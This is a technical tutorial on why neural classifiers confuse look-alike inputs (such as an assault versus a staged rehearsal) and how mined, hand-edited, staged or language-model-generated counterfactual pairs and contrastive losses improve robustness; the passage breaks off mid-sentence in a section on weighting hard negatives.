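# Training classifiers to tell real cases from look-alikes

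## Look-alike inputs and why classifiers confuse them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example messages into spam and ordinary mail, or videos into violent and harmless. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples that people have labelled. They can do very well overall and still do badly on look-alikes, which are inputs that resemble one class on the surface but belong to another.

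A service that screens videos for violence might receive two ten-second clips in which a man in a grey coat is standing on a pavement, a second man appears to shove him in the chest, and he falls. One clip shows an assault. The other shows two actors rehearsing, where the second man's hands stop at the coat and the man in grey throws himself backwards. The street, clothes and fall are the same in both clips. The service should flag the assault but not the rehearsal.

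### From features to a decision

A neural network turns a clip into a long list of numbers called features. Each responds to some property of the input, such as a fast arm, a body on the ground or a shaky camera, though real features rarely match a nameable property this neatly. The last layer of the network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off if the score is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a clip that scores 0.63 sets off the alarm and one that scores 0.27 does not. The inputs that score exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary, and to classify both clips correctly, the network has to place this boundary in the narrow gap between them.

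Those two scores come from a real case. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) ran a leading image classifier of the time on two neighbouring frames from a video of a fox. A person cannot tell the frames apart, but the classifier gave "fox" 27% on one and 63% on the other, so the boundary fell between two images that belong on the same side.

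A decisive feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the classifier is used. In the two clips, suppose the decisive feature is whether the shove moves the man's body. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. If most of the assaults in a training set come from phones and security cameras, and most of the staged fights come from film crews, then graininess is a spurious feature. Researchers also call such features shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes shortcuts as features that work on the training data and on test data of the same kind but generalise poorly beyond that.

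The assault and the rehearsal form an opposite-label pair, meaning two nearly identical inputs with different correct labels. Darkening the assault clip, or compressing it until the picture breaks into blocks, creates a copy that forms a same-label pair with the original, because the copy looks different but still shows an assault. The fox frames are also a same-label pair, and a very easy one.

A classifier can miss the assault, which is a false negative, or flag the rehearsal, which is a false positive. In a spam filter, either mistake usually does little harm. A setting is high-stakes when a single error of either kind can do serious harm. A missed assault leaves a victim without help, and a false gun alarm can send armed police into a school. False positives can also cause false negatives. After Facebook's systems failed to detect the livestream of the Christchurch attack in March 2019,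 vice president Guy Rosen warned in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that if those systems flagged thousands of video-game streams, reviewers could miss the real attacks among them.

### Why a good average hides the failure

If a test set holds 10,000 clips and 20 of them show staged shoves, a classifier that gets all 20 wrong loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, too small a drop for anyone to notice.

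A standard test collection called Waterbirds makes the same problem easy to measure. Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a photograph of a place, and the classifier has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The background usually matches the bird. According to the group sizes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), it doesn't match in only 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of such images and wrong on every exception.

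Real networks fall short of that extreme. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and measured 88.8% accuracy overall but 32.2% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately. Random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. On portraits where the task is to spot blond hair and blond men are very scarce, accuracy was 92.4% overall and 50.5% on the worst group. The problem also occurs in text. On a collection of online comments, the figures were 90.6% and 53.3%.

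The usual loss function explains why training stops at the background. This loss equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Each example's effect on the score is then proportional to 1 − *p*, so an undecided example, with *p* = 0.5, has fifty times the effect of one at 0.99. Once the network has used the background to reach 0.99 on most images, these images contribute almost nothing more, and as Li and colleagues explain, little signal remains to make the network use the bird. The exceptions still have an effect, but they are few, and a large network can memorise them individually.

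*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models often reached perfect accuracy on the training examples that were exceptions to the shortcut, then did poorly on new exceptions. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.) Checking on validation data did not help because it had the same skew, so choosing the model with the best overall accuracy meant choosing one that depended on the shortcut. When the spurious feature was very simple, such as background brightness, the models relied on it almost exclusively.

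### Reacting too much and reacting too little

Look-alikes are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which have a much larger literature. A classical adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to change the classifier's answer without changing the right answer. In an opposite-label pair, the right answer differs between the two inputs, so the classifier's answer should differ too.

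*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares the two failures. Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's label for *x*, *O*(*x*) is the true label, and *x*\* is an altered version of *x* within a small distance ε of it. The classifier labels the original *x* correctly.

- Too much reaction: *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*), on the assumption that *O*(*x*\*) = *O*(*x*).
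- Too little reaction: *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

The fox frames show a classifier reacting too much to meaningless changes, but classifiers can also react too little to meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and some classifiers still read it as a 3. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already attributed adversarial vulnerability to both problems. A classifier that gives the assault and the rehearsal the same label is also missing a meaningful change, though in this case the similar inputs occur in ordinary life, without an attacker.

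Training a classifier to ignore small changes, the obvious fix for overreaction, can make underreaction worse. To make their classifier more stable, Zheng and colleagues penalized differences between its outputs for an image and for a slightly noisy copy. This is sensible as long as the copy keeps the original's label. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier for which that assumption failed. For 87% of test images, the classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label under any alteration up to a fixed size. They then looked for alterations within that size that changed what people saw. The model agreed with people on 60% of the alterations generated automatically and on 12% of those made by hand, the latter roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. The guarantee held, but it also covered altered images whose correct label had changed.

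Fixing this with a better measure of distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for measures that always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. No general definition of a "small change" will separate, in advance, the harmless changes from those that alter the correct label.

Training a model to ignore look-alikes can also make it less responsive to real cases, and a test of accuracy can easily overlook the damage. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) shows this in a task where the right answer can be proved without human judgement. The networks pick out a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all its points. Attaching extra material by a single link cannot change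 the label of any original link, but attaching it by two links may close a loop that pushes one original link out of the tree. Training the model to ignore single-link additions reduced its unwanted reactions from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, but its response to two-link additions that did change the answer also fell, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Accuracy on graphs of the training size was essentially unchanged, so it did not reveal this loss.

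Dong and Qin also tried a different answer-changing edit, which altered a link's cost inside the original graph without attaching anything. The response to this edit stayed near 99.5%, so anyone who checked only this edit would have concluded that the training did no harm. The loss was also avoidable on this task. When they ran a conventionally trained model separately on each self-contained block of the graph, the unwanted reactions disappeared and the wanted ones stayed.

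### Where the confusion comes from

A classifier may confuse the two clips because it fails to use information available to it, because the labelling rule is unclear, or because the clip does not contain the answer. All three causes produce the same visible result, a wrong label, often with high confidence, but more training fixes only the first.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested for neglect by removing the backgrounds. Their network scored 73.8% on its worst Waterbirds group, compared with 32.2% for Li and colleagues' networks. Much of that gap is probably due to prior training on a large general image collection, which Li and colleagues' networks lacked. With the birds on plain grey, the network's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. When they repeated the test with training data that had no exceptions, so the background predicted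 the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without. The network had learned what the birds look like, but the weights in its last layer let the background override this. Retraining only that layer, on a small set with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background, greatly improved performance on the exceptions.

This repair has limits. It requires knowing which examples are the exceptions. When Li and colleagues used a version that balanced only the two classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, no better than before. The necessary information also does not always reach the last layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) applied the method to images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, where the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, still below the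 baseline of 87.75%. Even so, the input contained the information needed to classify the images correctly, and better training data could in principle have taught the network to use it.

An unclear labelling rule causes a different problem. Suppose a friend shoves the man in grey as a prank, and he lies on the pavement laughing. If the instructions don't say whether this is an assault, each annotator will decide privately, and the network will learn some blend of their habits. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. They also warn that annotators can all read a vague instruction in the same way and so agree perfectly on labels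 that miss the concept. Adding a thousand pranks labelled under the old instructions would only reinforce the problem, so someone has to write a better rule and label the clips again.

Some clips don't contain enough information for any rule to tell an assault from a rehearsal. Footage shot from across the road at night may not show the gap between hand and coat. Even in sharp footage, the gap is a reliable cue only if actors never agree to take a real shove, which they sometimes do, and the picture doesn't show consent. If an assault and a rehearsal produce identical inputs, they get identical scores, whatever the weights, and any threshold gets one of them wrong. If one in ten such clips is an assault, the best available score is 0.1 for all of them. Training can still appear to help, because a network can memorise the labels or find a new spurious feature that happens to fit, but the improvement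 won't carry over to new clips. More input helps, such as sound, the minute before the shove, or a phone call to somebody who was there.

A rough way to tell the causes apart is to show several careful people the clip exactly as the network receives it. If they can reliably say what happened and which label follows, the network is failing to use information in the clip. If they agree on what happened but disagree about the label, the labeling rule needs work. If they can't say what happened until they see a longer recording, the clip contains too little information. The test can be wrong because networks sometimes detect patterns that people miss, but it takes much less work than another round of training.

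### Winston's near miss

The idea of teaching a machine with look-alikes goes back to Patrick Winston, who introduced the "near miss" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970. A near miss is a negative example very similar to a positive one, ideally with a single difference. Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe the lesson step by step in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

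The program first converts each scene into a description of its objects and the relations between them. The teacher presents two upright blocks with a brick across the top and says that this is an arch, and the program stores the description. The teacher then presents the same blocks with the uprights pushed together and says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that they differ in the contact between the uprights, and adds a "rejection pointer" to that relation so that nothing with touching supports will match. In the third scene, also not an arch, the uprights do not support the top, so the program adds an "enforcement pointer" that makes support compulsory.

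The fourth scene has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it as an arch. This is a same-label pair, and it broadens the concept, which the near misses had narrowed. The program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges and finds "prism". After four examples, it defines an arch as a prism resting on two uprights that do not touch. Winston went through a similar sequence in a 2010 MIT lecture, with a repainted top block as the harmless change, and contrasted a program that learns "something definite from every example" with neural networks that need thousands.

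The speed depends on there being only one difference between the scenes. If the second scene had had both touching uprights and a wedge on top, the program would have had to guess which of the two disqualified it. The speed also depends on a vocabulary that already contained "touches" and "supports". Minsky and Papert wanted descriptions that keep the "essential" aspects of a thing and drop the "accidental" ones. This is nearly the distinction between decisive and spurious features, but in the blocks world people had done much of that sorting before the lesson began. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) notes that the teacher had to know how the program represented the concept internally and had to tell it which examples were near misses, and that Winston tested the method only on block scenes.

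A neural network has no list of named relations to inspect, so people training one on look-alikes have to control how the examples differ. They can edit an input or find two inputs that already differ in the right way.

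## How look-alike training examples are made

Ordinary training collections contain few look-alikes. One collection for violence detection has 1,000 YouTube clips of fights and 1,000 harmless clips. *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences* describes the harmless clips as simple actions like walking, playing, singing and eating. A network could probably separate most of the fights from these by how fast people move. It would not be penalized in training for flagging the rehearsal on the pavement, because the collection has no such clip. *Literature Review of Deep-Learning-Based Detection of Violence in Video* stresses the need for recordings of harmless events that resemble assaults.

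People can find look-alike examples by searching existing data for a model's mistakes, or make them by editing examples by hand, filming actors, or having a language model write new text.

### Mining a model's own mistakes

A hard negative is an example outside the target class that a model tends to place in it. To find them, developers run the current model over a large pool of data and collect its confident false alarms. People check the labels, add the examples to the training set and train the model again.

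*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the method to a face detector that Sung and Poggio built in the mid-1990s. Collecting faces is easy, but a "non-face" can be any patch of a photograph that doesn't show a face. Sung and Poggio began with all their faces and a small random set of non-faces. They trained the detector, ran it on more images, added its false alarms as new non-faces, and repeated the cycle. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same loop to train a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, so they didn't have to hand-pick a set of non-faces that covered every possibility.

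The method, now usually called hard negative mining, became standard because easy examples far outnumber hard ones. Shrivastava and colleagues put the imbalance in some detectors at 100,000 background patches for every object. Their version mines hard examples within each training step. The network scores about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, and a program sorts them by loss and uses only the 128 with the highest loss to update the network. The program also drops regions that overlap heavily with a higher-loss region, so that the same mistake does not count several times.

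Face detection needs almost no extra labelling, because once someone has marked every face in a photograph, any other detection is a false alarm. In violence detection, a person has to watch each clip. Skipping that step is risky because a high loss can mean that either the model or the label is wrong. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 clips labelled harmless, of which 1,000 show unnoticed assaults. A model that catches 90% of assaults and flags 1% of harmless clips will flag 900 assaults and 990 harmless clips. The mined "hard negatives" would then be 48% mislabelled, compared with 1% of the whole pool.

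*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on a large scale in training data for search engines. Each training example has a query, one or more passages that a person marked as relevant, and usually 20 or so mined passages that count as irrelevant only because nobody marked them. The researchers had a cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for relevant passages among the supposedly irrelevant ones, then had the more expensive GPT-4o recheck the passages it flagged. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, GPT-4o confirmed at least one such passage in 326,301 of 485,823 examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In the least affected collection they relabelled, the share was about 3%.

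Correcting the labels worked better than deleting the examples. Thakur and colleagues scored search models on 16 collections by how high they ranked relevant passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.508 with the original data, 0.506 after they deleted every affected example, 0.511 after they deleted only the mislabelled passages, and 0.515 after they relabelled those passages as relevant. *ARHN* (2026) describes another remedy, discarding candidates that are too similar to the known positives. This nearly defeats the purpose of collecting look-alikes, because the most similar candidates are the most useful.

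Mining also rarely produces a pair of examples that differ only in the decisive feature. A mined clip of a rehearsal will differ from the most similar clip of a real assault in street, clothes, camera and much else, so it does less to isolate that feature than Winston's near misses did.

### Editing by hand

An editor can make a look-alike by changing only the parts of a real example that decide its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and showed each one to two workers on a crowdsourcing site. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars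 to 8. In another, the editor changed a fantastic underground world to one that was "supposed to be" fantastic.

Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They accepted no revision for 60 reviews. For each remaining review, they chose one accepted revision at random, which left 2,440 pairs, split into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Training data that keeps both the original and the edited version is called counterfactually augmented data.

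They also applied the method to natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For a premise about students inside a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" is an entailment. One worker changed this hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which is a contradiction. Some workers edited only the hypothesis and others only the premise, and both groups wrote a version for each of the two other labels. Each original pair therefore had four revisions, and the total was 9,064.

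Editing a review took about five minutes. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or a little under a dollar for each revised example in the final data. That is affordable for a few thousand short texts but soon becomes expensive for a large training set.

Even with clear instructions, editors told to change a review "as little as possible" can choose different edits. Kaushik and colleagues compared the places that two editors had changed in each review. On average, both editors changed 25.5% of the places that at least one of them changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. A long review can be edited in many ways to reverse its label, and the dataset includes only one of them.

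The edits also tend to be simple. Workers who made a negative review positive most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and added words such as "great", "good" and "best". Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits lead to simplistic changes whether people or programs make them, so they generate looser rewrites instead. Looser rewrites are more varied, but they also change features other than the decisive one.

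### Staging with actors

Editing existing footage so that a shove misses is much harder than changing a word in a review. A film crew can instead record actors performing the act and its harmless double separately. The crew scripts both versions, keeps the performers, place and camera the same, and retains the takes in which a viewer can see the difference. *A New Approach for Abnormal Human Activities Recognition Based on ConvLSTM Architecture* describes the AIRTLab dataset, in which amateur actors performed both fights and harmless fast movements, such as hugs, in one room. The main costs are performers, space and safety measures, and they recur with every new pair.

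The weakness of staging is that the violent clips are also acted. If two actors agree to a hard shove and film it, the label "violent" can refer to the force of the shove, but not to a crime. A network can learn from such clips to tell a shove that lands from one that misses, but not to tell a real assault from a convincing performance, because every clip is acted.

### Generating text with a language model

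Language models can make edits like those that Kaushik's workers made, in much larger numbers. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first looked for phrases in a standard inference dataset that give the label away. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, the score is

log(count(*w*, *l*)) × log(P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*))

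where the count is how often the phrase and the label occur together, P(*l* | *w*) is the label's share among examples with the phrase, and P(*l*) is its share overall. "Nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, and all of them are contradictions. Each label makes up about a third of the data, so the phrase scores about 8.2. "In the" occurs in 33,127 contradictions, but only 42% of the examples that contain it are contradictions, so it scores about 2.4.

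The program then selects examples that contain the highest-scoring phrases and sends them to a language model, GPT-5-mini. The prompt has four main parts:

- It gives the model the role of an expert who extends inference datasets.
- It supplies the premise, the hypothesis and the label that the new pair should have, and forbids any change to the hypothesis.
- It asks for as few changed words as possible in the premise, for example to the subject, the action or the setting.
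- It defines each label for a single visual scene. For a contradiction, the new premise has to make the hypothesis physically impossible. For an entailment, it has to confirm the details of the hypothesis without repeating it.

In one example, the model edited a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them "inside", which changed the label for the hypothesis "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. Because the hypothesis stays the same, every suspicious phrase now appears once with each of two labels. The share of contradictions among examples with "nobody is" falls from 100% to 50%, so the phrase alone no longer predicts the label. The method produced 14,631 edited examples for training.

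*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The model breaks a text into short statements, changes those that decide the label, keeps those that contain spurious words and writes a new text from the result. To tell decisive words from spurious ones, the method has several classifiers each pick out the words that most affect their answers. Words that most of the classifiers pick count as decisive, and the rest count as spurious. This rule would wrongly count a shortcut as decisive if all the classifiers had learned it.

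Generation can also concentrate on cases that are difficult for the current model. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a text generator that applies eight kinds of edit, such as negation, insertion and a changed quantity. They then ran a classifier repeatedly on the outputs with random parts of the classifier switched off, and favoured sentences on which the runs disagreed. They measured disagreement as the uncertainty of the average answer minus the average uncertainty of the separate answers. If one run gives a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the measure is about 0.92 bits. If both runs give 0.5, the measure is zero. The measure is therefore higher for sentences that a few more labels might settle than for those that are simply ambiguous.

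Generators can also produce nonsense. The examples Balashankar and colleagues print include "A dog is embraced by the dog", which is labeled positive. The negative version adds "not".

### Checking that the label really flipped

If an edit doesn't change the correct label but the dataset records a change, training teaches the classifier to score two equivalent inputs differently because of a meaningless difference between them. A wrong label in a pair can therefore do more harm than one on an isolated example.

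Kaushik and colleagues had three workers who had not done the editing check each result in their inference data. If the three disagreed, the researchers checked the example themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data, including examples missing any of the four revisions.

Román Jaimes had two language models check whether each edit was small, whether the sentence was natural and whether the intended label was correct, and kept only the edits that both approved. The models had to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it left out did not exist. If the premise mentions only a man on a bicycle, "There is a dog" is a contradiction under this rule, though most people would probably call it neutral.

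Both checkers had to agree, but one of them was GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the edits and may well miss its own errors. Both also saw the intended label, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful one. A stronger check would hide that label and have the checkers assign their own. Thakur and colleagues used two models in sequence, which saves money, but the stronger model never reviews errors that the cheaper one misses.

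Balashankar and colleagues trained a separate classifier to do the checking. It predicts the edited sentence's label from the original sentence, its label, the edited sentence and the main classifier's answers for both. Because it gets both sentences, the checker can learn what particular edits do, for instance that adding "supposed to be" often reverses praise. They trained the checker on 100 edits that people had labelled and used it to label 900 more. A main classifier trained on the resulting 1,000 examples did about as well as one trained on 1,000 human labels. This is indirect evidence that the checker's labels were good, since they did not examine the quality of the labels. They also warn that a classifier's labels may drift, which they did not control for.

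### Traces of how an example was made

Correct labels aren't enough if the way people made the examples also predicts the label. For example, when workers had to write a sentence that contradicted a scene, simple negation was an easy way to do it, so the phrase "nobody is" became a clue to the label. For a scene of a boy in a large pool, the contradiction was "Nobody is in a pool". Román Jaimes trained a classifier on only the hypotheses (the sentences workers wrote), without the scenes, and it still reached 61.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%.

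Editing can leave traces too. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the inference data, a similar classifier did hardly better than always choosing the more common answer. The workers edited positive and negative reviews in equal numbers, which makes the traces in the reviews less harmful, because knowing that a review was edited doesn't help predict its label. If they had only turned negative reviews into positive ones, every edited review would have been positive, and a classifier could have used the traces to predict the label.

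A trace of editing that is equally common in both classes can still mislead a classifier when combined with another feature. In the original reviews, the word "horror" is associated with negative sentiment. Editors reverse the sentiment but keep the genre, so in the edited reviews "horror" is associated with positive sentiment. A classifier that can recognise editing could learn to treat "horror" as negative in originals and positive in edits, without learning to recognise praise.

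The generated inference data has a more severe form of this problem. Every original example with "nobody is" is a contradiction, and the program always turns contradictions into entailments. If the language model's wording is recognisable, a classifier can label a "nobody is" example a contradiction when the premise is ordinary and an entailment when it is machine-written. It would get both halves of every such pair right without comparing the sentences. Román Jaimes does not report a test for this.

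The room in a staged video may identify it as staged. If a developer adds studio clips of harmless scuffles to a collection of real assaults from security cameras, a classifier can separate the two perfectly by detecting the studio wall. Mined examples share features typical of their source, such as a film channel's logo.

The remedy in each case is to make examples with both labels by the same process. A studio that films the harmless clips should also film the violent ones. A language model that rewrites a premise to change the label should also rewrite the original premise without changing the label, to create a same-label pair in the same style. Developers can then test for traces of the process by training one classifier to predict how each example was made, and another to predict the label after they have removed the decisive part of the input. If the second classifier does better than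 chance, the rest of the input still contains clues to the label.

### A specification for ten pairs of violence clips

The plan below combines staging with these checks. Ten pairs are enough to find faults in the labelling rule and the filming before anyone pays for a thousand pairs, though they are far too few to train a network from scratch.

Under the rule, a clip is violent if one person's blow or shove visibly moves another person's body, regardless of consent.

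| Pairs | Violent clip | Harmless clip | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A shove lands and knocks the person back | The hands stop just short and the person throws himself back | Training |
| 4–5 | A shove lands and knocks the person back | The hands rest lightly on the chest and the person throws himself back | Training |
| 6 | As in pairs 1–3 | As in pairs 1–3 | Test of a familiar difference |
| 7–8 | The fall begins when the shove lands | The fall begins first and the hands only brush the falling body | Test of a held-out difference |
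| 9–10 | A kick knocks the person's leg back | The kick hits a suitcase beside the leg and the person hops back | Test of a held-out difference |

Both clips in a pair have the same performers, clothes, place, light, camera position, length and compression, and neither has sound. Both end in the same way, so the fall or the hop does not reveal the label. The suitcase stands beside the leg in both, and the performers wear the same padding under their clothes. The crew films the violent version first in half of the pairs, so that fading light and tired actors are not associated with one label.

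The place and performers vary between pairs. Pairs 1 to 5 rotate through three places and several performers, and everyone takes both roles. Pairs 6 to 10 use a new place and new performers. The crew films every version twice, the second time in different coats, giving each clip a same-label partner and bringing the total to 40 clips.

Three people who have seen neither the script nor the filming label the clips one at a time, in random order, using the written rule. They may answer "cannot tell". The crew keeps a clip only if all three give the label planned in the script. A fourth person then watches each pair side by side and lists every difference. The crew refilms the pair if any difference was unplanned.

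Pairs 6 to 10 are used only for testing, not for training or adjusting the classifier. The timing of the fall and the object that the kick hits vary only in these test pairs. Pair 6 is a control. If the classifier gets it right but fails on pairs 7 to 10, the new place and performers are probably not the cause, although a single control pair is weak evidence. A pair counts as correct only if the classifier labels both clips correctly, so a classifier that calls everything violent gets half of the clips right but none of the pairs.

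A performer who is about to take a real shove may brace for it, which could give away the label. To check, the crew ends each clip just before the hand or foot arrives, or before the fall if that comes first, and asks someone new to guess the label. Random guessing on 40 clips would give about 20 correct answers, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. If the guesser gets 27 or more right, the crew has to refilm the takes that gave the answer away or start the clips later.

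## How training on pairs changes a classifier

The simplest way to train on checked pairs is to add both members of each pair to the training data as ordinary labelled examples. This can stop a classifier from relying on the background, as an example with only two features shows.

### A worked example

Suppose each clip has two features. The decisive feature *c* is +1 if the shove moves the other person's body and −1 if it doesn't. The background feature *b* is +1 for grainy footage and −1 for clean footage. The label *y* is +1 for a violent clip and −1 for a harmless one. In the training data, *c* always equals *y*, and *b* equals *y* in 90% of clips.

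A logistic classifier gives *c* a weight *u* and *b* a weight *v*, computes the score *s* = *uc* + *vb*, and turns it into a probability of violence, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). This one has no bias term, which would be a constant added to every score. The loss for a clip is again −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. To reduce the loss, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average, over all clips, of

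(1 − *p*) × *y* × the feature's value.

The first step goes as follows:

1. Both weights start at 0, so every score is 0. For every clip, *p* is 0.5, and so is 1 − *p*.
2. The product *y* × *c* is 1 for every clip, so its average is 1. The update for *c* is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. The product *y* × *b* is 1 in 90% of clips and −1 in 10%, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The update for *b* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

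With a step size of 1, *u* becomes 0.5 and *v* becomes 0.4. A rehearsal in grainy footage (*c* = −1, *b* = +1) then scores −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, which corresponds to a 47.5% probability of violence, so the classifier only just gets it right. If the gap between hand and coat is hard to see and *c* is only −0.5, the score is −0.25 + 0.4 = 0.15, and the classifier wrongly flags the rehearsal as violent.

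Now give each clip a twin with *c* and *y* flipped and *b* unchanged.

| Clip | *c* | *b* | *y* | *y* × *c* | *y* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, grainy | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its twin | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Violent, clean | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Its twin | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Every pair contributes +1 and −1 to the average of *y* × *b*, so that average is 0. The average of *y* × *c* is still 1, because *y* and *c* both change sign between twins. The first update is 0.5 for *c* and 0 for *b*, and the blurred rehearsal now scores −0.25, which classifies it as harmless. Later steps don't give *b* any weight either. As long as *v* is 0, *p* is the same for every clip, so the twins' contributions keep cancelling.

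Longer training on the original clips would also have corrected the blurred rehearsal. The weight *u* keeps growing, while *v* levels off near 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), where the exceptions balance the other clips. But this depends on *c* being visible in every training clip. A real network has to learn to detect *c*, and it may memorise the exceptions first. Doubling the number of ordinary clips wouldn't help, because the first update for *b* would still be 0.4.

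Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the same cancellation for any number of features. They use Fisher's linear discriminant, which in their simplified setting weights each feature by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance. Twins make the class averages of an unedited feature equal, so its weight is zero. Useful features that the editors never change also get zero weight, a side effect that Fan and colleagues call "myopia".

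### Cross-entropy on the enlarged data

The average of −log *p* over a dataset is the cross-entropy loss. With *N* original examples and *N* twins, it is

L_CE = −(1/2*N*) Σ (log *p* + log *p*′),

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct labels of an original and its twin. The formula is the usual one, and only the data have changed.

The effect can be large. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) trained a simple network on the original film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. It got 55.3% of the edited test reviews right, little better than guessing. Adding the edited training reviews raised this to 88.7%, while accuracy on the original test reviews fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.0%.

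Cross-entropy treats the two examples in a pair as unrelated. The training program usually shuffles the examples, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones are paired. Other objectives use the pairing.

### Contrastive loss

A contrastive loss acts on a network's representation, the list of features that goes into the last layer. It pulls the representations of same-class examples together and pushes those of other classes apart. For an example *x*, another example *x*⁺ of the same class and several examples *x*⁻ of other classes, a common version is

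L_con = −log [ e^(sim(*x*, *x*⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(*x*, *x*⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(*x*, *x*⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The sum runs over all the *x*⁻ in the batch, the small group of examples used in one training step. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar examples. With τ = 0.3, a twin whose similarity to *x* is 0.9 contributes e³, or about 20, to the sum, and an unrelated clip with similarity 0.1 contributes about 1.4, so the loss pushes *x* away from its twin about 14 times as strongly as from the unrelated clip.

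Cross-entropy only requires a boundary between a real case and its look-alike, so their representations can remain close together. The contrastive term moves them apart, which should make the decision less sensitive to noise. It also makes direct use of same-label pairs by pulling their representations together.

A contrastive loss does little good without suitable examples. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a classifier to detect sexist messages. On messages that people had edited to remove the sexism, ordinary training gave 49.2% accuracy, a contrastive loss without twins gave 22.6%, and cross-entropy with human-edited twins gave 91.8%. The contrastive loss pulls all the sexist messages together, which can strengthen any feature they share, including a spurious one. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying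 Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports only marginal gains from a contrastive loss alone and larger gains after adding generated twins.

### Weighting hard negatives

Hard negatives can count for more in a contrastive loss even when they have no twin. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, give each negative a weight proportional to

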